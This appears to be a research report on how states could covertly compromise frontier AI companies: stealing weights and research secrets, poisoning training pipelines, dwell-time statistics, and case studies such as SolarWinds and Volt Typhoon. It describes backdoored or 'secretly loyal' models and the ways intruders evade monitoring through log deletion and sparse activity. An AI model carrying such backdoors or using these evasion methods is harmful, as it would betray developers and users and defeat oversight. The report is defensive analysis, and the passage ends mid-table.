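# Detecting long-term covert compromise of frontier model weights and training pipelines

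## What an undetected intruder could take or change

A covert compromise is an intrusion that the victim does not know about. Here the victims are companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and the intruders of most concern are states. Security specialists call such an attacker an advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a government, that seeks lasting hidden access to a network. How much harm an APT could do with a month or a year inside an AI company depends on what the company keeps on its network and which part of that the group wants.

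### Weights, checkpoints and the training pipeline

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

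Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a study of weight theft by the US research organisation, put training costs at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Besides the weights and the computing power to run them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in its calculations, and may be able to work that out from the weights. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on defending AI companies against states, warned in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

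Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and can return to one if training goes wrong. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

The training pipeline consists of the data, code, machines and staff procedures used to produce a finished model. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it public. In post-training, it learns how to behave with users from smaller sets of examples and human ratings, most of which come from private sources, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

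### Who and what has access

A company has to keep its weights accessible in order to use them. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, public service over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Most weights are stored in data centres, but Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk that some were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, and expected companies to scale this back.

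According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, a second employee must approve any request for access to Claude's weights, and only approved, company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold them. The report also lists Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places where customers can use the main Claude models, so the machines that need protecting belong to several companies.

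An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The definition of an insider is also disputed. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request access for a limited time. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* objects that no ordinary reading of "insiders" includes employees of Amazon or Google.

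Access to the pipeline is wider still. Banerjee and Aarne point to junior researchers and engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives do. Contractors are involved less directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes data-labelling vendors whose workers use Anthropic's models for assigned tasks. AI models also have access. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that enters Anthropic's production software. An intruder who could steer an AI coding agent could influence much of what the company builds.

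### Copying, reading and tampering

An intruder who wants the weights has to find a copy, gain read access to it and move it out of the network (exfiltration). The files run to terabytes, which makes exfiltration awkward, but it only has to succeed once. After that, the intruder has a reason to stay only if a better model is on the way.

Long-term access helps an intruder more in stealing research secrets than in stealing weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these secrets as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. They are worth stealing because methods improve so fast. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance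 in language models halved roughly every eight months. A stolen weight file gives a thief one working model, but a thief with a training method can apply it to every model they build afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The study's example is the technique of training models on human feedback. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made each of their own models more useful. Some secrets become outdated within weeks and others stay useful for years, so an intruder can continue to gain by reading new material.

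Copying and reading breach confidentiality, while tampering breaches integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly altered a system. Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be as crude as a political slant, or it can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. For example, a coding model might write subtly insecure software only when it recognises a government project. The most extreme form they describe is secret loyalty, where a model schemes for the attacker without any trigger. They did not think the models of the time were capable of this, but expected that later ones might be.

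Without breaking in, anyone can plant text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it. But they cannot know whether the text will survive the developer's filters. An intruder with access to the company's systems has much less doubt, because they can study the filters and write data that passes them. They can also reach the private post-training sets, or train a corrupted model elsewhere and swap it for the real checkpoint. Thiergart observed that stolen research secrets allow better-informed sabotage, so a group that has spent a year reading a company's research may tamper far more skilfully than a new arrival.

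### What late detection can still save

Stolen weights cannot be recalled, because nothing the victim does to its own network affects the thief's copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks were public, but knowing about them did not make the weights recoverable. Legal take-down requests can help a little in some circumstances because, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out, large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. A state that runs a stolen model in its own data centres has no reason to comply with such requests.

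Detecting an intruder before they copy out the weights can prevent the theft, but detecting them afterwards protects only what they have not yet taken, such as the next checkpoint, the next model or next month's research. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but discovering the theft does not speed this up.

A developer can usually repair some of the damage from tampering. If it finds a poisoned dataset, it can go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning and retrain from there. If the model is already in use, the developer can withdraw it. The amount of repair needed depends on how far the model has spread. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional story set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives plant a backdoor in a popular American coding agent and the developer's researchers discover it nine months later. By then the agent has written nearly all new code in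 the country. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned, so government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure. The story assumes almost total reliance on a handful of agents, so it is close to a worst case. Still, it seems right that the repair grows as the model spreads, from repeating one training run in the first month to rewriting everybody's software in the ninth.

A developer can undo an intruder's changes by going back to a clean checkpoint, but it has to know which checkpoints are clean, and the longer the intruder was inside, the fewer it can trust. The developer may also be unable to make up the lost time. Thiergart argued that once AI systems do much of AI research themselves, progress could be so fast that a company or country set back by sabotage never catches up.

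### Dating an intrusion

The usual measure of an undetected intrusion is dwell time, the time from the intruder's first access to detection. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found a median of 14 days across its 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). An intrusion has other dates that are easy to confuse with first access and detection, as in the following invented example.

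| Event | Date | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| First access: an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password | 10 January | 0 |
| Theft: a checkpoint leaves the network | 2 April | 82 |
| Detection: an analyst notices an odd login | 9 September | 242 |
| Full removal: the company closes the intruder's last way in | 20 November | 314 |
| Public disclosure | 15 February | 401 |

The dwell time is 242 days. Detection after day 82 was too late to protect the weights. Suppose that on 2 April the intruder also altered a post-training dataset, and that the company released the resulting model on 1 July. Customers have been using the model for 70 days when the intrusion is detected. That is bad, but much better than if they had used it for another year.

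In this example, the company removes the intruder ten weeks after detecting it. This kind of delay is realistic. Kutscher describes malware on network equipment that routinely survives both reboots and standard clean-up, so a company can know about an intruder well before it has managed to remove it.

The date of first access is often the hardest to establish. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher warns that this leaves them unable to see how a long intrusion began. With that policy, the invented company's oldest record on 9 September would date from 11 June. The company would find signs of an intruder but no trace of the stolen password or of the checkpoint being copied out. It might then report a dwell time of three months and wrongly believe that nobody took the weights.

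Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published dwell times therefore cover only intrusions that someone detected and chose to disclose.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How long an intruder stays hidden also depends on who it is. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a defence should stop attacks of that class.

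| | Attacker class (OC) | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely to stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one person with legitimate access | Likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders |
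| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Likely to stop most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording is more cautious for the highest levels, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The classes describe operations rather than countries. The leading cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets, so an AI company may face either class of operation from the same state. Each class includes the abilities of those below it, so a state can recruit an insider as well as break in. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said its protections were not designed to stop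 state programmes aimed at the company or sophisticated insiders.

The levels were designed for weight theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended them to research secrets, with the same five attackers but separate requirements, so a company might reach level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable scale for tampering.

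## How long intrusions last, according to incident investigators

Most published dwell times come from security companies that investigate break-ins for other organisations. The victim normally knows when it first noticed something wrong, so the end of the dwell time is easy to date. The beginning is harder to date because investigators have to work backwards through logs, files and malware until they run out of traces.

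### How investigators date an intrusion

Kutscher measures the length of Mandiant's cases from the first evidence of malicious activity, which can be automated activity that no attacker was watching. In one ransomware case from 2025, an employee's browser visited a compromised website and picked up malware. About 70 minutes later the malware installed a tool belonging to another criminal group, and about 45 minutes after that the group began exploring the network. An investigator who looked only for human activity would have dated this intrusion almost two hours late. That error hardly matters here, but it could grow to months if a patient intruder got in and waited before doing anything.

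Stolen passwords make the start harder to find, because a login with an employee's real password looks much like the employee. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an annual study by a British security company, put 42% of root causes down to compromised credentials without being able to establish how the attacker got them. To produce it, Sophos reconstructed the timeline of each case, put questions to the investigators who had led it, and dropped cases that remained unclear. That left 661. Even so, exact start times are rare. For a chart of the hours at which attacks begin, Sophos had usable times for only 321 cases from almost three years of work. (The chart covers only four types of attack, so the comparison with 661 cases in a single year is a little unfair.)

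The measured duration ends when somebody detects the intrusion, and Mandiant sorts its cases by who detected it. Detection is internal if the victim's own staff or security tools raised the alarm, and external if police, a security company or another outside body told the victim. In the remaining cases the attacker told the victim, usually in a ransom note.

### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. Intrusions went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

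When Kutscher announced the figures, he attributed the rise in the median to attackers' growing sophistication, particularly at evading defences. The full report gives more weight to the mix of cases, which included many involving espionage or North Korean IT workers. The change in mix seems the better explanation. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, so the median would probably have risen even if every kind of attacker had been as easy to find as before.

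Kutscher also breaks the cases down by length:

| Dwell time | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, without ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16.0% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36.0% | 23.9% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13.0% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 18.0% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 years or more | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

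In 2025, 11.6% of Mandiant's cases lasted more than six months, 6.0% more than a year and 0.2% five years or more. Mandiant does not publish the number of cases, but the 2025 percentages all fit a total of 412. If so, about 25 intrusions lasted more than a year and only one lasted five years or more, so the data provide little evidence about how the longest intrusions end.

The long cases also became slightly rarer between 2024 and 2025, while the median rose. The increase came from intrusions that lasted between a week and six months.

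### Who notices

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. Outside organizations told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in 14%.

Dwell time varies widely with who reveals the intrusion. The median was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves, seven when the attacker announced the intrusion, and about 25 when an outside body told them. Kutscher compares those 25 days with 11 in 2024 and calls the increase significant. Some of the increase may come from a change in counting, because Mandiant's older statistics on external detection include ransom notes, which tend to arrive early.

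The 52% figure is the share of intrusions that victims found themselves, among those that were detected and reached Mandiant. It is not a company's chance of catching an intruder. It leaves out cases where a company finds an intruder and deals with it alone, so victims' share of all detected intrusions is probably higher than 52%. It also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, and including those would lower the victims' share, perhaps by a lot.

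The share also changes sharply from year to year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa it rose from 41% to 60% in a single year, and in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region from 31% to 49%. A different set of clients is a more likely reason than security teams improving that much in twelve months.

Espionage cases should differ from these averages. In ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time and from an outside body 15% of the time. In all other cases, they learned of it from the attacker 10% of the time and from an outside body 37% of the time. Spies have no reason to reveal an intrusion, so victims would have to rely on their own monitoring or a tip from outside.

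### From 416 days to 14

Mandiant's yearly figures for median intrusion length go back to 2011. In that year, the median intrusion had lasted well over a year when the victim learned of it, and almost all victims learned of it from someone outside the organization.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Median when the victim found it (days) | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | 6% |
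| 2012 | 243 | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 52% |

The drop from 416 to 243 days coincided with a sixfold rise in the share of intrusions that victims found themselves. That share cannot explain the faster detection in later years, because it has varied between 31% and 62% since 2012 and was lower in 2025 than in 2016, 2017, 2018, 2020 or 2021. Internal and external detection both became faster. Between 2015 and 2022, the median fell from 56 days to 13 for internal detection and from 320 to 19 for external.

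Dwell times fell partly because attackers changed their behavior. When Mandiant published its 16-day median for 2022, Infosecurity Magazine reported the company's view that the fall did not necessarily mean defenders were getting better at spotting attacks, because many attackers now wanted victims to notice them sooner so that they could be paid. This explains quick ransom notes, but those do not count as internal detection, which also sped up. Either monitoring improved or criminals in a hurry became easier to detect before they struck, and probably both happened.

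The series mixes spies with criminals, so it does not show on its own whether intrusions by states are being found sooner. The share of cases lasting more than a year fell from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025, but the same fall would have occurred if the number of shorter cases had nearly quadrupled and every spy had stayed hidden as long as before.

### Why Sophos finds three days

Sophos publishes a comparable series with shorter medians, starting with its 2020 cases. CXO Insight Middle East's *Sophos* (2022) reported medians of 11 days for 2020 and 15 for 2021. Sophos' *It Takes Less Than a Day for Attackers to Reach Active Directory* (2023) reported 10 days for 2022 and eight for the first half of 2023. The median then fell to four days, and to two in 2024. It was three for the year to October 2025.

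The companies serve different customers. In the latest Sophos data, 84% of cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half from organisations with 250 or fewer. Customers who pay Sophos analysts to monitor their systems around the clock accounted for 69% of cases. The median dwell time was two days for these customers and five days for organisations that called Sophos in only after something had gone wrong, or six days for the latter group if ransomware cases are excluded.

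Sophos (2025) acknowledged that the median fell from four days to two largely because it had added the monitored customers to the dataset. Sophos (2026) said the median had "declined to three days", although that was a rise from the previous year's two. Among customers who called for help after the event, the median did fall by 29%, from about seven days to five.

Some of the gap between five days and two is surely a benefit of monitoring. But analysts who watch a network all day also open cases on small incidents, many of them short, that an unwatched company would never notice or pay someone to investigate. The customers differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show how much earlier monitoring would have caught the same intruder.

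Small samples also make these medians less reliable. In Sophos' data for 2022, from 152 investigations, the median length of intrusions without ransomware fell from 34 days to 11 in a year, while the median for ransomware fell only from 11 to nine. The two-thirds fall is too sudden for better defence alone to explain.

Even a median detection time of three days can be too slow to stop a theft. In the latest Sophos cases where attackers took data, they typically did so a little over three days after getting in, and were detected less than two hours later.

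### Which way the biases push the figure for states

The 14-day median is a poor guide to how long a state's intrusions last, because it covers a mix of cases in which financially motivated attackers are prominent. Of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 30% involved some attempt to make money and 23% involved extortion. Ransomware lowered the 2025 median only slightly, although security writers often blame it for pulling the median down. It made up 13% of cases and had a median of nine days. As the breakdown by length shows, leaving it out barely changes the share of intrusions discovered within a week, since most of the short cases did not involve ransomware, and the median still falls between eight and 30 days. The espionage median of 122 days avoids this problem because it includes no ordinary ransomware cases, but it has other problems, not all of which bias it in the same direction.

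Missing logs make intrusions seem shorter than they are. Sophos (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42% of the cases it had handled between January 2022 and mid-2023, and in 82% of those the attackers had disabled or wiped them. By 2025 neglect was the bigger cause. Missing logs were mostly unavailable rather than deleted, and cases in which they had expired had doubled, largely because some firewalls keep records for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. Mandiant still saw attackers removing traces in about a quarter of its 2025 investigations. Kutscher describes one suspected state group that deleted login records and falsified the dates on files, which made the usual substitutes for logs unreliable too.

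A missing start date can lower the espionage median without changing the overall median. If an intrusion lasted 300 days but its oldest surviving trace is 90 days old, both figures are above the overall median of 14 days, so that median does not change. But the intrusion would be counted below the espionage median of 122 days when it should be above it. Espionage cases are long enough for this to happen often. In BRICKSTORM, a campaign by a suspected Chinese group, the average intrusion lasted 393 days, longer than the 360 days for which even some of the more careful organisations keep their logs.

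Investigators can also date an intrusion too early by confusing two intruders. In one 2025 case, a criminal group that specialises in breaking into networks passed its access to a ransomware gang. While Mandiant was still helping the victim recover, the same group got in again through an unrelated download and passed that access to a different gang. Treating the two as one intrusion would have overstated how long the second gang had been inside. This error is probably much rarer than a missing log, because it requires two intruders in the same network.

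The 122-day figure might also be too high because investigators have to work out what an intruder wanted before they can call a case espionage. Mandiant could not determine the motive of 37% of the groups it saw in 2025. For example, many intrusions through a flaw in SAP's business software went no further than gaining a foothold and looking around. An intruder who is thrown out on the third day has had little time to reveal a motive, so some of the shortest espionage cases were probably classified as unknown.

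Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations with a problem they could not handle alone. A well-defended company that spots a state's hackers within hours and shuts them out may never call Mandiant, so the median omits that short intrusion. But governments deal with some of the most serious cases in secret, and those could well be longer. It is unclear whether these gaps make the median too high or too low overall. The regional figures suggest that a change of clients can matter a lot. Between 2024 and 2025, the median for Japan and the Asia-Pacific region rose from six days to 15, while the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 27 to 20.

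An AI company also differs from Mandiant's average client. It may well watch its network more closely than most espionage victims do, which would shorten the dwell time. But the espionage median covers every campaign that Mandiant recognised, including many against targets that were not national priorities. A state that put its best people on a leading AI company would presumably take more care to stay hidden than the attackers in a typical campaign.

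The largest bias comes from intrusions that nobody has detected. Investigators cannot include them, and they are the cases in which the intruder hid best. Suppose, as an invented example, that states carry out 100 intrusions, that victims eventually detect 60 of them, and that the median length of those 60 is 122 days. If the 40 undetected intrusions all last longer than the detected ones, the median of all 100 falls between the 50th and 51st shortest. The true median is then at least as long as 50 of the 60 detected intrusions, which could easily mean more than a year.

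Mandiant counts an intrusion in the year it investigates it, so one that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2028 is absent from the 2025 figures. If espionage is increasing, as the doubling in the share of espionage groups may indicate, recent intrusions outnumber old ones, but the data include only the recent ones that somebody found quickly. This biases the figures further toward short intrusions. Survival models, the statistical method for durations that have not yet ended, can correct for this only with an estimate of how many intrusions are still running.

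Nobody has a good estimate of that number. If victims in the example had detected 45 of the 100 intrusions instead of 60, the median would be undefined, because more than half of the intrusions would have gone undetected.

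## State intrusions that stayed hidden for months or years

Individual cases can show how state hackers avoid notice and how they eventually get caught. Investigators or governments have published long accounts of five of the seven intrusions described here. The evidence for the other two, at the chipmaker NXP and the security company F5, is mostly press reports and company statements. Investigators or anonymous sources blame Russia for SolarWinds and China for the other six. None of the victims was an AI company, although the hackers in the first case were looking for AI research, among other things.

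### UNC6508: 26 months in a medical research institution

In September 2023, hackers broke into a server at a medical research institution in North America, and they were still active there in November 2025. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) investigated the case for Google and describe it in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. Google attributes the intrusion to a Chinese espionage group it calls UNC6508.

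The server ran REDCap, a web program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Google could not establish how the group got in, but saw it probing other institutions' servers for outdated versions of REDCap, which administrators can leave running beside the current one. Three months later the group installed malware that recorded users' passwords as they logged in and that survived software updates. It collected passwords for more than a year. Some also worked for an administrator's account on the internal network, so the group could enter with a genuine login. It then misused an ordinary feature of the email system to copy any message containing certain words to an outside Gmail account.

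Those search terms covered military strategy, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes, AI and medical research. Whitsell and colleagues describe the terms but not the matching messages, so it is unclear whether the group obtained any AI research. Spelling mistakes in the list suggest that someone maintained it by hand. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. If the outbreak prompted that entry, the group was still updating the list nearly two years after breaking in.

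Accounts of this case say that the group stayed hidden for either more than a year or more than two, and both figures come from Google. The shorter figure is how long the group waited before it used the stolen passwords to enter the internal network. The whole intrusion lasted about 26 months. According to CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected*, it was discovered in November 2025, the same month it ended, so the dwell time was also about 26 months.

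Google noticed the group and told the victims, but it has not said what first alerted it. It may have started from the account that received the copied messages, since Google runs Gmail and closed that account, but this is a guess. Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims "likely represent only a fraction of a larger campaign".

### BRICKSTORM: equipment that nobody was watching

Security teams usually watch a network through monitoring software installed on its laptops and servers. Many appliances cannot run that software, including edge devices (equipment at the border of a network, such as VPN gateways and firewalls) and some of the machines that manage an organisation's other servers. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of break-ins by suspected Chinese groups that took advantage of this. Mandiant had been responding to the break-ins since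 March 2025, mostly at law firms, outsourcing companies, software providers and other technology companies in the United States.

The hackers put their malware, BRICKSTORM, on appliances. Many victims had no complete list of these machines and did not collect their logs. From there the hackers used valid credentials, which the malware had probably captured, to reach other systems. In some cases they read the email of developers and system administrators. In several cases they logged in to the victim's internal code store with a genuine account and downloaded whole repositories. An AI company would keep its training code in a similar store.

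The 393-day average length of these intrusions is not directly comparable with Mandiant's espionage median, because a few very long cases could have raised the average. Expired logs lowered the average by hiding the start of some intrusions.

The hackers used new malware and internet addresses for each victim, so traces found in one network were almost useless for detecting them in the next. Searching old backups worked better. In several cases the hackers had deleted BRICKSTORM from the live machine, but investigators found it in a backup made before the deletion. Mandiant also knew of customers who had found the malware by scanning their own backups. At one victim, the hackers installed another copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive for months.

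*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a victim that hackers entered in April 2024. According to passages quoted in Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*, they still had access on 3 September 2025, at least 16 months later, and had exported cryptographic keys from a server that handles logins. There are probably more such victims. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations to find the hackers once they looked, according to The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*.

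### SolarWinds: tampering with a build system

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers altered Orion inside the company's build system, the set of machines that turns its programmers' code into the product customers install. Of the seven cases, this is the closest to tampering with a training pipeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The hackers gain access to SolarWinds' network |
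| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They begin inserting a backdoor into Orion releases |
| June 2020 | They remove their code from the build system |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye, a security company that used Orion, tells SolarWinds about the backdoor |

The backdoor went unnoticed for 296 days, and the hackers cleaned up the build system about halfway through that period. Inspecting the source code would not have revealed it, because SolarWinds found that the hackers had not changed its code repository. They inserted the backdoor during the build. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* concluded that this probably happened before SolarWinds digitally signed the product, which would explain why the altered file had a valid signature. A customer who checked the signature would have learned only that the file came from SolarWinds.

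The hackers also used the backdoor sparingly. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimated that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. CyberScoop put the number of victims at nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies.

FireEye was among them. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021), submitted to Congress, describes how the company found out. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff followed up and learned that the employee had no new phone. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation for weeks. They took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor only after they had exhausted nearly every other lead.

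The hackers had by then been in FireEye's network for several months. They were hard to detect partly because they were rarely active. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* quotes Mandia describing three hours of activity one day, then nothing for a week, then another couple of hours. The other victims learned of their intrusions from the police or a business partner. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Senator Mark Warner complained that the US government's multibillion-dollar cyber defences had not detected the operation either.

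SolarWinds' first timeline of the intrusion began in September 2019, with the earliest suspicious activity its investigators had found by then. Months later, they found evidence that the hackers had been inside since at least January 2019. The company still could not say when or how the hackers had got in.

### Storm-0558: a stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, explains how the group did this.

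When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company issues a token, a small file that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had a copy of a key created in 2016 and could use it to sign its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made Microsoft's email service accept tokens signed with it for government and business accounts, so the hackers could pass as the owners of those mailboxes.

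The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department had paid extra for a log of every access to its mailboxes and had written its own rule to flag unusual ones. The rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but analysts checked it and called Microsoft on 16 June. Few if any of the other victims had the log, and Microsoft could not supply past records to customers who had not been paying for them.

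The earliest access Microsoft could find was on 15 May, a month before the State Department discovered the intrusion. But Microsoft's logs normally went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that the hackers might have started earlier. Because 15 May is almost exactly where the logs began, it is poor evidence of when the hackers first got in. Microsoft also misdated one of the break-ins at first, telling the Commerce Department that the hackers had entered on 21 June, but later logs showed that their first access was on 6 June.

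Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but nine months after the intrusion was discovered it still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained it. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation. It soon realised it had no evidence for this explanation, but took six months to correct it. Its best remaining guess is that the group took the key during an earlier intrusion into Microsoft's corporate network, between April and August 2021. In that intrusion the group used the account of an engineer who had joined through an acquisition and whose device it had probably compromised beforehand. If the group took the key then, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

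A signing key, like model weights, can be stolen by copying it and leaving the original in place. The State Department detected the use of the stolen key, but nobody detected the theft. To use the key, Storm-0558 had to keep returning to Microsoft's service, where a customer could see the results and Microsoft could shut the group out by cancelling the key. A state that runs stolen weights on its own computers does not have to return to the victim. The case is therefore more worrying for weights than its one-month dwell time suggests.

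### Volt Typhoon: at least five years

In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and others warned in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. This was the longest of the seven intrusions, and it had little to do with theft. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

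Volt Typhoon usually got in through flaws in routers, VPN gateways and firewalls. It then obtained administrators' passwords and used tools already on the victim's machines, so there was little or no malware to find. It deleted selected logs, and in some cases it may have avoided logging in outside office hours. Above all, it did very little once it had working accounts, mostly returning just to check that they still worked. In one network it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

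Five years is a better guide to how long a state might wait inside an AI company for the next model, or for a good moment to tamper with one, than to how long a theft in progress would stay hidden. An intruder who wants only to keep its access can avoid much of what monitoring looks for, but copying terabytes of weights is harder to hide. A frontier AI company also ought to do better than some of Volt Typhoon's victims, which were small organisations with limited security.

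### NXP and F5: chip designs and source code

A Chinese group known as Chimera was in the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. Most of what the public knows about this comes from a 2023 report in the Dutch newspaper NRC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*, the group first got in with credentials from earlier data leaks and stole intellectual property, including chip designs. Techzine reported that the group came back every few weeks to collect more.

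The security company Fox-IT, rather than NXP, discovered the group while investigating Chimera's September 2019 break-in to the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline. Fox-IT noticed connections involving NXP's internet addresses, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*. By then the group had taken "large amounts" of sensitive data. It is unclear how much it took or exactly which designs, so we cannot tell from this case whether a transfer the size of a model's weights would have stood out. NXP mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it did not expect a material effect on its business.

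F5, an American security company, learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers had gained access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP, a set of products that many large companies and government agencies use. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that the hackers had stolen parts of the source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. People familiar with the matter blamed Chinese state hackers, according to a second Bloomberg Government report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted in *F5 Security Incident* that independent reviewers found no sign of tampering with F5's code or build system.

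F5 waited 67 days to announce the breach, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The company described the access as "long-term" and "persistent" but did not say how long it had lasted (The Hacker News, *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code*, 2025). F5 is the sort of target that most resembles an AI company, but the dwell time in its breach is not public.

### What exposed the hackers

| Intrusion | First known access | Discovery | Time hidden | Who noticed | What exposed it |
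|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508, at one medical research institution | September 2023 | November 2025 | About 26 months | Google | Not disclosed |
| BRICKSTORM, at many US companies | Often unknown | From March 2025 | 393 days on average | Mandiant and some of the victims | In several cases, malware in old backups |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | December 2020 | At least 23 months | FireEye, a customer | A second phone on an employee's account |
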